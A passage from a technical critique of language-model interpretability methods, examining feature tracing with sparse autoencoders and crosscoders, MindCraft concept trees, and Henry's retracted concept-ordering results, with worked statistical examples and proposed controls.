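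On Gemma 2 2B, the multi-layer SAE left 21% of the variance unexplained, compared with 9% on GPT-2 small. Replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised Gemma's prediction loss by 1.48, about twice the increase for GPT-2 small. Tracing features across layers with this SAE would therefore miss a good deal of the information Gemma uses.

Crosscoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, share a dictionary differently. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as a variant of the SAE for studying features shared between layers. A crosscoder reads all the chosen layers at once and gives each feature a single activation, but a separate direction for each layer:

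$$h=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_{\text{enc}}^{(l)}x_l+b\Big),\qquad \hat{x}_l=W_{\text{dec}}^{(l)}h+b_l$$

A crosscoder feature can have a different direction at each layer, which allows for rotation, and the length of the direction at each layer shows where the feature contributes most. But those lengths are the same for every input, so a feature cannot end at layer 9 in one sentence and layer 15 in another.

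In both designs, persistence is partly an assumption. A dictionary entry is defined as the same feature at every layer, and limited dictionary size favours sharing one entry between layers over using several. A feature that spans many layers in a shared dictionary is therefore weaker evidence of persistence than a match between separately trained SAEs, although separate training adds its own noise.

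### Do the predecessors fire at the right time?

Laptev and colleagues first tested whether features with similar directions tend to be active at the same time. They took 250 samples from each of four data sets (general web text, simple synthetic stories, mathematical text and Python code) and five tokens from each sample. For every active feature at every layer, they checked which of its three best matches were also active. This gave eight groups, including "only the earlier stream" and "none".

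The groups had different similarity scores, as the method predicts. For instance, attention scores differed significantly between "only the MLP" and "the MLP and attention" in every test. But the MLP's match was active in both of these groups and the stream's match in neither, so the MLP and stream scores should not have differed. The MLP scores differed in 72% of tests and the stream scores in 67%. With this much data, a significance test detects even small differences, which are little evidence of whether a cosine can sort one feature correctly.

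Two other results limit the conclusions the labels support. The largest group was "none", so the rule found no active predecessor for many active features. The same feature could also be in different groups on different tokens, so a label such as "newborn" may apply to a feature in one sentence but not in another.

### Removing the predecessor

The second test was causal. The team took 35 texts, chose five tokens from each, and sampled up to 25 active features per token at each of layers 6, 12 and 18, which gave 13,106 cases. It then removed a feature's predecessor from the activations and checked whether the feature switched off. Removal subtracts the predecessor's direction $d$ multiplied by its activation $a$:

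$$h\leftarrow h-a\,d$$

Removing the most similar predecessor switched off the target much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five most similar. The difference was largest when the predecessor was in the earlier stream.

This is causal evidence that the target's activity on that token depended on content along the removed direction, which correlation can't establish. The comparison with a random choice also shows that the ranking is informative, since the best match has more effect than the runners-up. But this evidence doesn't show that the best match is the target's ancestor, because geometry alone could produce the same result.

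An SAE detects the target by measuring how far the stream extends along a reading direction $w$. If $w$ has length 1, removing the predecessor directly changes the target's input by

$$\Delta=-a\,(w\cdot d)$$

Removing a predecessor that has an activation of 10 and a direction with a cosine of 0.8 with $w$ lowers the target's input by 8, whatever the relationship between the two features. Suppose the other four candidates have the same activation and cosines of 0.4, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.25, and the target is 5 above its threshold. Removing the first candidate switches off the target, but removing any one of the others lowers its input by at most 4. Choosing the best match therefore works every time, compared with one time in five for a random choice, even though the calculation doesn't use any information about which candidate is the target's ancestor.

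(The team chose predecessors by comparing writing directions, not reading directions, but the two tend to be similar for a given feature.)

The problem is especially clear for MLP predecessors, because adding the MLP's output to the stream is the last step of the layer, so the network computes nothing between the removal and the measurement. For predecessors in the earlier stream, attention and the MLP run in between and can add to the direct effect or cancel some of it.

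The missing control is an unrelated direction with the same cosine. One way to make it is to combine $w$ with a random direction $u$ of length 1 that is perpendicular to it:

$$c=0.8\,w+0.6\,u$$

Subtracting $10c$ also lowers the target's input by 8 through the direct route. If the target falls by the same amount as before, the original result comes from overlap with the reading direction. If removing the supposed predecessor lowers the input by 12 and the control lowers it by 8, the extra 4 is evidence that the layer uses that feature to compute the target. A random direction may disturb the network in unusual ways, so a second control could remove other active features whose combined overlap with the reading direction is the same.

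The test also showed that the method misses causes. In most cases the target switched off only after the team removed all its active predecessors. Often it stayed on even when none of the predecessors the method had identified was still active.

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, measured how often decoder cosine similarity misses links between features in Pythia-160M. They looked for cases where a feature in the stream at layer 7 and a feature in the next MLP's output jointly predicted a target feature at layer 8. They then removed the MLP feature and called the effect strong if the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations. In 88.0% of the 38,125 strong cases, neither earlier feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the target. With a threshold of 0.4, the figure was 62.1%. In a partial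 check on Gemma 3 4B, it was 53.6% at the 0.7 threshold.

These percentages probably overstate how many important links the cosine misses. They are based on combinations of features, so one influential MLP feature can be counted many times, each time with a different feature from the stream. A modest change can also count as "strong". If a feature has an activation of 10 on 0.5% of tokens and zero on the rest, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.7, so a fall from 10 to 8.6 qualifies.

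When the MLP feature had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the target, 70.2% of combinations had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all combinations tested. A high cosine is therefore a useful sign that one feature affects another, though geometry alone would produce much of this increase. A low cosine is poor evidence that two features are not linked.

### Twenty-five links in a row

Tracing a feature from the first layer of Gemma 2 2B to the last requires 25 links, one between each pair of adjacent layers. If each link is correct with probability $p$ and errors are independent, the whole chain is correct with probability $p^{25}$.

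| Correct links | Chains intact after 5 steps | Chains intact after 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 7% |
| 95% | 77% | 28% |
| 99% | 95% | 78% |
| 99.6% | 98% | 90% |

Even a rule that is right 95% of the time for each pair of layers would get nearly three quarters of full histories wrong somewhere if its errors were independent. They are unlikely to be fully independent, though. If the same 5% of features caused all the mistakes at every layer, 95% of histories would be entirely correct. The true share of correct histories could be anywhere between these two cases, and nobody can calculate it without knowing which links are correct.

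Balagansky and colleagues compared chains of matches between adjacent layers with direct matches between distant layers. The chains gave adequate results over short distances, especially in later layers, but diverged from the direct matches over longer ones. Direct matching can also be wrong, but the divergence means that at least one of the two methods makes more errors as distance increases. Laptev and colleagues use chains because features' meanings change too much for direct matching over long distances, so they have no simple way to check the result.

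One of their graphs starts from a layer 12 feature for mentions of London and leads back to features about fashion. This link could be mistaken, but it has some outside support, because other researchers had already found that strongly amplifying the London feature made Gemma write about fashion and design. It is a single example, chosen by people who knew about the earlier finding, so it cannot show how often such graphs are right.

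### Births and deaths at a single layer

If two SAEs are trained on the same activations from the same layer, no concept can appear or disappear between them, so any unmatched features must result from the SAEs' training or the matching rule. Researchers can use the number of unmatched features to estimate how much turnover they would see between layers if no concepts changed.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their initial weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds.

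Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a higher figure with smaller dictionaries. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. They matched each feature to the most similar direction in another SAE and accepted the match if the cosine was at least 0.7, a rule close to that of Laptev and colleagues. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. By this rule, about a quarter of the features in one SAE would seem to disappear in another SAE trained on the same layer, and about a quarter of the second SAE's features would seem to be new.

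Suppose the same rule finds no match for 40% of features between two neighbouring layers. If training noise and real change are independent, and $t$ is the share of features that really end, then

$$0.75\,(1-t)=0.60,\qquad t=0.20$$

Half of the apparent deaths would be noise. This correction is rough because SAEs that start from the same initial weights may agree more than those with different seeds, and the amount of noise depends on the kind of SAE.

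The noise may be somewhat lower for Gemma Scope, which uses a type of SAE called JumpReLU. On GPT-2, 3–5% of JumpReLU features reappeared in almost no other run, compared with 9.8% in the main experiment. Even so, only 60–62% reappeared in nearly all runs. Longer training helped the main type of SAE, but about 8% of its features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Removing the unstable features did little damage to the SAE's reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. Together, the unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, and planted features that shared a small region were unstable in the same way. Many apparent deaths may therefore occur because SAEs divide the same content into different features. The matching rule does pass one negative control.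 When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, even though automatic descriptions of the features could still score well.

The amount of training data also has a large effect. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a feature as recovered only if its reading and writing directions both matched the same reference feature, each with a cosine above 0.7. For one common type of SAE, 2.2% of features were recovered after 5 million tokens and 28.9% after 50 million, even though reconstruction at 50 million was about as good as the reference's. Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on billions of tokens, so this problem should affect them much less. But good reconstruction does not guarantee that another training run would find the same features.

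Two features that match in direction may also have different effects on the output. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in image networks by removing a feature and, separately, its match from an SAE trained with a different seed. The two removals had nearly the same effect on the output for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. The share was 0% when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches, so the similar effects were not an artifact of the test.

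Li's formula for the difference between what two features add to the layer shows how demanding a real match is. Relative to the first feature's contribution, the squared difference is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between their directions, $\rho$ measures how closely their activations agree, and $r$ is the ratio of their activation sizes. With $c=0.7$ and perfect agreement in when they fire, the smallest possible value is $1-0.7^2=0.51$. Li allowed at most 0.25 for the final output, and used the same limit for a cheaper check at the layer itself. Two features at the usual threshold of 0.7 therefore cannot add nearly the same thing to the stream, even if they always fire together.

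Noise in SAE training could also produce trends that look like development. Laptev and colleagues report much uncertainty about where features come from in layers 0 to 5 of Gemma 2 2B, and fewer new features after layer 18. They suggest that concepts form early and later layers mostly pass them on. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAE features in Gemma 2 and GPT-2 generally become more stable with depth, and that in GPT-2 most features with a match in the next layer were stable. Some of the decline in apparently new features may therefore occur because SAEs are more reproducible in later layers. Separating the two explanations would require training SAEs with several seeds at every layer.

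## Concept trees and the layer where two meanings part

Researchers can also look for branching without tracking features, by changing one word in a prompt, running the network on both versions, and finding the layer where the activations start to differ. In *MindCraft*, Tian, He and colleagues (2025) use this approach to draw Concept Trees, which they say reveal "exactly when" concepts diverge from a shared representation. This is an unusually clear claim about branching. They also suggest practical uses, such as finding the layers where a model begins to treat "the male doctor" and "the female doctor" differently.

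### From one changed word to a tree

One of their prompts is "You are a powerful leader making decisions." They change "powerful" to "powerless" and compare the two runs at the last token, because that token can draw on the whole prompt and the model uses its vector to predict the next word. In each layer, the network multiplies every token's current vector by a learned matrix, $W_V$, to get a value vector, $v$, which holds the content that attention can copy from that token.

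Tian and colleagues don't compare the value vectors directly. They first apply singular value decomposition to $W_V$. This gives a set of perpendicular directions $u_i$, each with a singular value $\sigma_i$ that measures how strongly the matrix stretches vectors along it. They then take the component of $v$ along each direction and multiply it by the singular value:

$$C=[\,\sigma_1\langle v,u_1\rangle,\ \sigma_2\langle v,u_2\rangle,\ \ldots\,]$$

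They keep the ten components with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero, which gives $\tilde{C}$. The score for layer $l$ is the cosine similarity between the results for the two prompts, $X$ and $X'$:

$$s_l=\cos\big(\tilde{C}_l(X),\tilde{C}_l(X')\big)$$

The branching layer is the first layer where this score is below 0.9. If the score is never below 0.9, the two words count as inseparable for the model.

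To build a tree, Tian and colleagues change several words in a prompt, one at a time. In a prompt about a mayor who makes bus rides free, the word pairs are mayor/citizen, free/expensive, everyone/students and happy/angry. All the pairs start in one group at the root, and each leaves the group at its branching layer. If free/expensive branches at layer 3 and happy/angry at layer 5, the tree forks at those two layers. Tian and colleagues interpret early forks as coarse or important distinctions and late forks as finer ones.

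### Six prompts and an emphasised year

The main experiments use six prompts and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Alibaba. In a prompt about a patient with diabetes, the pairs metformin/insulin and diabetes/hypertension branched before March/July. In one about an exam, good/bad and mom/dad branched before 99/100. In one about a dropped glass ball, the pairs for "physics" and "break" branched before building/table. The other three prompts concern an injured man, a helpful classmate and the mayor. Tian and colleagues conclude that the trees highlight conceptual differences rather than surface differences between tokens.

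However, they used the results to judge which words mattered. It isn't obvious that mom/dad should matter more than 99/100 when the question is how to feel about a grade. A better test would measure how much each swap changes the model's next-word probabilities, then check whether the swaps with the largest effects branch first.

Word position may also explain some of the order. In the glass-ball prompt, "physics" and "break" come after "building", so they are closer to the last token. Position can't explain everything, though, because "diabetes" comes before "March" and "good" comes before "99".

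The paper's best experiment changes the context and keeps the word pair the same. The prompt is about a follow-up appointment in March 2024. When Tian and colleagues added that "2024 or 2025 is extremely important", the pair 2024/2025 branched earlier. They take this as evidence that the method captures importance in context.

But the added words also repeat both years just before the last token. A control would be to add that "2024 or 2025 is completely unimportant". If the years still branched earlier, the repetition would explain this better than the emphasis.

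### A correlation from 29 word pairs

Tian and colleagues also checked whether the branching layer simply reflects the distance between two words' input embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer. Across all six prompts, the Pearson correlation between embedding distance and branching layer was −0.218 (p = 0.255). They took this to suggest that the organisation of concepts is separate from the embeddings.

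A non-significant result from so few words can't establish that there is no relationship. The p-values imply 29 word pairs in total, with four to six per prompt. The 95% confidence interval for the overall correlation runs from about −0.54 to 0.16, so the data are consistent with both no relationship and a fairly strong one. If the true correlation were −0.3, a study of 29 pairs would find a significant result only about a third of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 85 pairs. For a prompt with four pairs, a correlation has to be above 0.95 or below −0.95 to be significant.

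The exam prompt did show a significant correlation of −0.836 (p = 0.038), meaning words further apart in the embeddings branched earlier. This could be luck, since six independent tests have about a 26% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 when no relationship exists. The evidence supports Tian and colleagues' more cautious statement that embedding distance can't fully explain when words branch, but it doesn't rule out a substantial effect.

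### Branches in a smooth curve

A threshold will find a branching layer even if nothing branches. Suppose the similarity between two versions of a prompt falls by 0.01 at every layer:

$$s_l=1-0.01\,l$$

The pair "branches" at layer 6 with a threshold of 0.95, at layer 11 with 0.9 and at layer 21 with 0.8, though no layer is special. The table adds two pairs whose similarity declines just as smoothly but faster.

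| Fall per layer | Threshold 0.99 | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

At a threshold of 0.9, these three pairs give a neat tree with forks at layers 3, 6 and 11. At 0.99 the tree is almost flat. Tian and colleagues saw a similar contrast on the diabetes prompt. The words separated too early at 0.99 and very late at 0.7, and both trees were flat. They chose 0.9 because it gave the most coherent hierarchy. That is a sensible way to get a readable diagram, but a hierarchy obtained this way isn't evidence that the model has one. Biologists have the same problem when the number of clusters determines how many forks a method finds.

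Real curves may be less smooth than this. For powerful/powerless, Tian and colleagues report that the value vectors stayed similar until about layer 10 and then diverged sharply. A sharp drop in similarity is much better evidence of an event at a particular layer, because many different thresholds would pick out the same layer. But their theory also allows for gradual declines, which they interpret as movement along a curved surface in activation space. If both sharp and gradual declines are taken as concept formation, the shape of the curve can't be evidence against the claim.

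Even a sharp drop could come from the measurement. Each layer has its own $W_V$, so the score can change even when the network's representation does not. Suppose the last token's vectors in the two runs are (10, 1) and (10, −1) at both layer 9 and layer 10. If layer 9's matrix leaves them unchanged, their cosine similarity there is 0.98. If layer 10's matrix then multiplies the second coordinate by five, they become (10, 5) and (10, −5), and the similarity falls to 0.6. Applying one fixed matrix at every layer would show whether the vectors themselves had moved apart.

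Keeping only the ten largest components can also exaggerate a difference. For example, a value vector might have twelve components of nearly equal size. If a tiny change swaps two of the top ten for the other two, the vectors before and after the change share only eight of their ten remaining components, and their similarity drops from almost 1 to about 0.8. Real components vary more in size, so the effect will usually be smaller.

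The raw value vectors hardly separated. When Tian and colleagues compared them directly, they needed a threshold of 0.99 to get any separation. Describing a vector along a complete set of perpendicular directions doesn't change its angle to another vector, so the extra separation must come from the weighting by singular values and the cut to ten components. They interpret it as greater sensitivity, and it may be, but a more sensitive method can also produce more false alarms. Measuring how many would require testing pairs that should not separate.

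### The same threshold in other models

A cosine similarity of 0.9 means different things in different networks. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared residual stream vectors for words such as "bank" in sentences that gave them different meanings. In GPT-2 small, the average cosine distance (one minus the similarity) was 0.069 in the early layers and 0.215 in the middle ones, so a similarity threshold of 0.9 would put the branch around the middle. In Llama 3.2 3B, the median distance was 0.48 in the early layers, already past that threshold.

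As a control, Scott and colleagues compared the same word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the early layers of the Llama model, the median distance was 0.113, which is a similarity of 0.887. The 0.9 rule would therefore have split a word like "cat" into two concepts. Scott and colleagues measured whole vectors at the word itself, so their numbers don't carry over directly to MindCraft, but they show that a threshold needs calibrating for each model.

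They also found that, in all three models they tested, the two meanings were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together, while the difference between the next-word predictions kept growing. When they moved a late-layer vector from one sentence into the other, about 95% of the ten most likely next words matched those of the sentence the vector came from. The late-layer vectors were more alike than the middle-layer ones but still carried the difference in meaning. The MindCraft rule records only the first crossing of the threshold, so it would miss any later return across it, including in curves with several peaks.

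### A tree from any list of numbers

The tree shape adds no evidence of its own. Tian and colleagues compare each word only with its replacement, so each pair gets one number. Any list of numbers can be drawn as a nested tree by removing the pairs from the group in order of their numbers. If someone rolled a die for each of the four pairs in the mayor prompt and got 3, 5, 5 and 2, the tree would fork at layers 2, 3 and 5.

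Tian and colleagues also used the diabetes prompt to draw trees for Mistral, LLaMA and other Qwen models, and found similar hierarchical branching. Since every model must produce some tree, it would be more useful to test whether the same words branch in the same order, using a rank correlation between models over many prompts.

A researcher could test for a real tree by putting several words, one at a time, in the same place in a prompt and comparing every pair. Suppose "happy" and "glad" stay together until layer 9, while "angry" separates from both at layer 5. The three pairs then branch at layers 5, 5 and 9. In any tree where groups only divide, at least two of the three pairs must branch at the earliest layer, so branching layers of 5, 7 and 9 would not fit. Across many sets of three words, a researcher could count how often this rule fails, allowing an error of a layer or so.

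### When the changed word reaches the last token

The most serious problem is that MindCraft analyzes only the last token. In the leader prompt, this token is the same in both runs, so its starting vector is the same too. *Sightline* (2026) notes that only attention moves information between tokens in an ordinary transformer. The two runs can therefore differ at the last token only after attention has brought in information that depends on the changed word.

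High similarity in the early layers is thus partly guaranteed, and it doesn't mean that the model treats "powerful" and "powerless" alike, since the vectors at the position of the word itself differ from the start. The branching layer may simply be where attention has moved enough of that difference to the end of the prompt.

Experiments on other models suggest that this delivery often happens around the middle of the network. In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) made the same kind of one-word change to sentences like "John studied hard, so he was able to pass the exam", replacing "so" with "yet". They patched activations between the two versions in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. Patching at the position of "so" or "yet" changed the model's answer in early to middle layers, while patching at the last token flipped the answer only from about layer 15. Someone who looked only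 at the last token could conclude that the model first distinguishes "so" from "yet" in the middle of the network, even though the difference affects the answer earlier, from another position.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, found the same kind of handover with facts. They gave models the question "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the vector at "Italy" with one for "France". The models answered "Paris" if the replacement was made at any layer up to a clear transition point, and "Rome" if it was made later, because by then they no longer used the information at that position. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a similar shift, from a changed noun to the final token, in three newer models.

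Information can also reach the last token within just a few layers. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied sums such as A + B + C in Llama 3 8B. For the first 15 layers, they removed any information that tokens had about the other numbers in the sum. They then let the last token attend to the others only at layers 15 and 16, counting from 0. The altered model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the original solved. This shows that late delivery is enough for these sums, although the unaltered model may also move some information earlier. If a researcher changed one number in such a sum, the altered model's representation at the last token could not change before layer 15, even though the number was in the prompt from the start.

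Attention may move information from important words sooner, which could explain why the emphasised year branched earlier. That would be an interesting finding about when information moves between tokens, but it would not show that one concept had split into two.

### The best reply, and how to settle the question

Tian and colleagues' best reply is that the pattern repeats. They compared honest/untruthful, fair/biased and powerful/powerless in three prompts, each with five random variations of the context, and the similarity curves had much the same shape. The drop is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one sentence.

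However, the delivery explanation also predicts this consistency. If Qwen tends to move information to the last token at particular layers, unrelated word pairs should separate at about the same depth. The agreement between three quite different concepts could therefore reflect when Qwen moves information rather than anything about the concepts.

They also found that the difference between the two runs points in an increasingly similar direction from one layer to the next, which they interpret as the concept stabilising. The residual stream would produce this trend even if each layer added something random. If every layer adds a perpendicular piece of equal length to the difference, the cosine between the difference after $l$ layers and after $l+1$ layers is

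$$\sqrt{\frac{l}{l+1}}$$

This is 0.71 after one layer, 0.95 after ten and 0.98 after twenty. The difference becomes more stable because each new piece is a smaller share of the total.

The easiest way to test the branching claim would be to try more thresholds. Tian and colleagues tried three on one prompt. Running many thresholds on all six prompts would show which branching layers stay the same. If the score falls from 0.97 to 0.6 in one step at layer 12, every threshold between those values gives layer 12. If the branching layer moves steadily as the threshold changes, it reflects the choice of threshold more than the model.

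Word swaps that preserve meaning would provide a negative control. Changing "powerful" to "mighty", or "metformin" to its brand name "Glucophage", should have much less effect than changing them to "powerless" or "insulin". The two kinds of swap should match in token count and embedding distance, and there should be enough meaning-preserving swaps to estimate a false-alarm rate. The result is hard to predict. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) found that rewrites with the same meaning also strongly changed a different aspect of models' internal geometry, sometimes more than edits that changed the meaning.

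The delivery explanation needs measurements at other tokens. A researcher could calculate the score at the changed word and at every token after it, then add neutral text before the last token to see whether the branching layer moves. A more direct test would block attention. Suppose powerful/powerless normally branches at layer 12. The researcher could stop the last token from attending to the changed word, or to any token between them, until layer 18. (It should still be able to attend to the first token of the prompt, because Mamidanna and colleagues found that blocking this ruined performance.)

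If the two runs then separate at layer 19, the first layer whose value vector can contain the delivered information, the branching layer marks the word's arrival. If they never separate, the model probably fetches the word only at the blocked layers, which also suggests that the branching reflects delivery. If they separate only several layers after the word arrives, and the layer stays the same across thresholds and synonyms do not cause a separation there, Tian and colleagues would have good evidence that the last token's representation develops a distinction at that layer.

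## The Concept Allocation Zone and an ordering that did not reproduce

MindCraft's branching layer depends on where a researcher puts a threshold on a curve. Henry instead uses the curve's shape to define a Concept Allocation Zone, a range of layers around a peak in how well a model separates texts that express a concept from texts that don't. He used these zones to test whether concepts form in the same order in different models. His question resembles the claim about BERT, but it covers concepts such as negation and credibility in about 30 models.

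Henry published the first version of the paper in May 2026 and the second in August. In the second, he retracts several results from the first, including the ordering. The two versions used mostly the same models, so the change came mainly from the data and the method.

### From two sets of texts to a curve

For each concept, Henry collects pairs of texts, one that expresses the concept and one that doesn't. He runs them through a model and records the residual stream at the last token after every layer. The separation at layer $l$ is

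$$S(l)=\frac{\lVert \bar h_A^{(l)}-\bar h_B^{(l)}\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A^{(l)}+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B^{(l)}\right)}}$$

The numerator is the distance between the two groups' average vectors. The denominator measures the spread within the groups, using each group's total variance over all dimensions. If the averages are 6 apart and each group has a variance of 36, then $S=1$. If every vector doubles in length by a later layer, the distance becomes 12 and the variance 144, so $S$ is still 1. The score therefore doesn't rise just because the residual stream grows with depth.

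$S$ is above zero even when a concept is absent, because two random groups of $n$ texts have slightly different averages. This gives a value of about $\sqrt{2/n}$, or 0.09 for 250 texts. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, separation for credibility peaks at 1.17, so the two groups of texts clearly differ. The difference may not be in credibility, though, because the groups could also differ in other ways.

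Like MindCraft's, the curve is measured at the last token, so a rise may only mean that information has arrived from elsewhere in the text. Henry lists the fixed token position as a limitation and has not tested other positions.

### Zones that cover every layer

When a curve has several peaks, Henry calls the lowest point between two neighbouring peaks a saddle point and uses it as the boundary between zones. Suppose $S$ is 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.0 at layers 0 to 7. The peaks are at layers 2 and 6 and the saddle point is at layer 4, so one zone runs from layer 0 to layer 4 and the other from layer 4 to layer 7.

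The first zone always starts at the first layer and the last zone always ends at the final one. Every layer therefore belongs to a zone for every concept, so the statement "layer 10 is in a negation zone" can't be false. If the curve has only one peak, that peak's zone covers the whole network. This happened in 113 of the 493 combinations of model and concept in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry's companion paper.

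The number of zones and the positions of their peaks do carry information, and so does each zone's score:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{prominence}}{\bar S}\times\left(1+\frac{C_{\text{peak}}}{\bar C}\right)\times\sqrt{\frac{\text{width}}{L}}$$

Prominence is the height of the peak above the higher of the two low points beside it. $\bar S$ is the average separation over all layers, and $L$ is the number of layers. $C$ is the share of the variation in a layer's activations that lies along a single direction, so the middle term favours layers where this share is high.

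A peak counts if its prominence is at least 0.5% of the highest separation, so even very small bumps can qualify. Such bumps need a negative control, but Henry's companion validation study included one for only 5 of 28 base models (models without instruction tuning). The score is also a weak guide to importance. In that study, removing a concept's direction at some high-scoring early zones had almost no effect, while removing it at some lower-scoring late zones cut separation by about 30%.

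### The order of seven concepts

Henry predicted that concepts would form in a consistent relative order across models. To test this, he compared each model's order with a consensus order for all the models, using Kendall's τ. For every pair of concepts, τ checks whether the two orders agree on which comes first:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs that agree}-\text{pairs that disagree}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

τ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders, and 0 on average for unrelated orders. Seven concepts make 21 pairs. If swapping two neighbouring concepts changes one pair from agreement to disagreement, τ falls by 2/21, or about 0.095.

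In version 1, the median τ was 0.473 and all 26 base models had a positive value. For version 2, Henry recomputed the result on 29 base models with all seven concepts. The median was 0.05, only 17 of the 29 values were positive, and the p-value was 0.54. He changed the verdict from "partially supported" to "not supported".

| Analysis | Median τ | Pairs in the consensus order |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.473 | 74% |
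| Version 2, main peak chosen by the current scoring method | 0.05 | 52% |
| Version 2, tallest peak | 0.43 | 71% |
| Validation study, 17 concepts | 0.404 | 70% |

The second and third rows use the same models, texts and curves, and differ only in the rule for choosing a concept's main peak when it has several. With seven concepts, a τ of 0.05 means 11 pairs agree and 10 disagree, while 0.43 means 15 agree and 6 disagree.

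An invented example shows how the two rules can disagree. In a 24-layer model, separation rises from 0.1 to a peak of 1.05 at layer 6, falls to 0.75 at layer 12, rises to 1.10 at layer 18 and ends at 1.00. The peak at layer 18 is taller, but the curve falls by only 0.10 after it, so its prominence is 0.10, compared with 0.30 for the peak at layer 6. If the average separation is 0.85 and $C$ is average at both peaks, the scores are 0.50 for layer 6 and 0.17 for layer 18. Choosing the highest score therefore places the concept's formation a quarter of the way through the network, while choosing the tallest peak places it three quarters of the way through.

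Close scores also cause instability. Negation in GPT-2 XL has peaks at layers 13 and 19 with scores of 0.44 and 0.41, so a small change in the texts could move its main peak by six layers.

Neither rule is obviously right. Researchers would usually look for a concept's best layer at the tallest peak, while the score gives more weight to peaks that stand out from their surroundings. It would be a mistake to choose the tallest-peak rule because it gives the higher number. The results suggest that the depth of greatest separation follows a loose common order, but the depth of the most distinct zone doesn't. The claim that "concepts form in the same order" is too vague to cover both findings.

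### How much a τ of 0.4 means

With only seven concepts, the result for any one model is weak evidence. Of the 5,040 possible orders, 602 have a τ of at least 0.43 with a given consensus, so a random order would agree this well about 12% of the time. Stronger evidence has to come from agreement across many models, but the models in this study are not independent, because eight of them are different sizes of Pythia, trained on much the same data.

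Comparing each model with a consensus averaged over all the models can also inflate τ, because each model is partly compared with itself. By a rough calculation, 29 models with completely random orders would still have an average τ of about 0.13 with a consensus that included them. This effect is much too small to explain a median of 0.473, but it is larger than the recomputed 0.05. A researcher can avoid it by leaving each model, and preferably its whole family, out of the consensus it is compared with.

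Henry says that the exact method behind the version 1 figure cannot be fully recovered from the published description. However, version 1 reports a τ of 0.077 for GPT-2 medium, which is impossible with seven concepts and no ties, since the nearest possible values are 0.048 and 0.143. Version 1 also describes the consensus as covering 17 concepts. The original 0.473 may therefore have come from the larger set, in which case the fall to 0.05 partly reflects a change of concepts, and the 17-concept figure of 0.404 is the closer comparison.

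The τ of 0.404 is the best remaining evidence for a common order. A value that high is harder to get by chance with 17 concepts than with seven, and Henry rates the prediction as partially supported in his validation study. But the order depends on what he measures. The validation study ranks concepts by their main peak, which puts exfiltration (the unauthorised transfer of data) last. *Geometric Evolution Maps* ranks them by the layer just after the main zone, which puts exfiltration 12th of 17 and moves certainty from the middle to second last.

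The choice of texts also affects where concepts peak. The seven-concept analysis used pairs written by one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Henry also tested four models with pairs from 14 generators. Broad categories of concept kept their order, but the peaks of individual concepts moved by a median of 9.4% of the network's depth. In a 48-layer model, that is between four and five layers, enough to swap the order of many neighbouring concepts.

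### Other results that changed

| Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|
| 3.4 zones per concept in each model | 2.20 |
| Causation in GPT-2 XL has peaks near layers 13 and 25 | Only the peak at layer 25 remains |
| Credibility in GPT-2 XL peaks at layer 29 | It peaks at layer 45 |
| A concept's direction changes abruptly at saddle points, in a "phase transition" | Rotation coincides with saddle points no more often than in a permuted baseline |
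| Matching depths align best across models | Verdict withdrawn and left to later research |

The first three changes arose because Version 1 used an older data set, which had about 200 pairs per concept but was labelled as having 250. Rebuilding the set moved credibility's main peak from 60% to 94% of the way through GPT-2 XL. A peak that moves this far when the texts change is a poor basis for saying when a model forms a concept. Repeating the analysis on random subsets of the pairs, as Saelens and colleagues did with cells, would have shown how unstable the peak was.

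The "phase transition" was a claim about development, and it failed for a different reason. Directions change sharply at many layers, so some of those changes will fall near saddle points by chance. The permuted baseline estimates how many, and the real data did not exceed it. The two peaks of a concept still have quite different directions, with average cosines between 0.12 and 0.41. The model may represent the concept in two ways, or one representation may rotate gradually between the peaks. Henry no longer chooses between these explanations, and because the result fits both, it can't establish that a concept branched.

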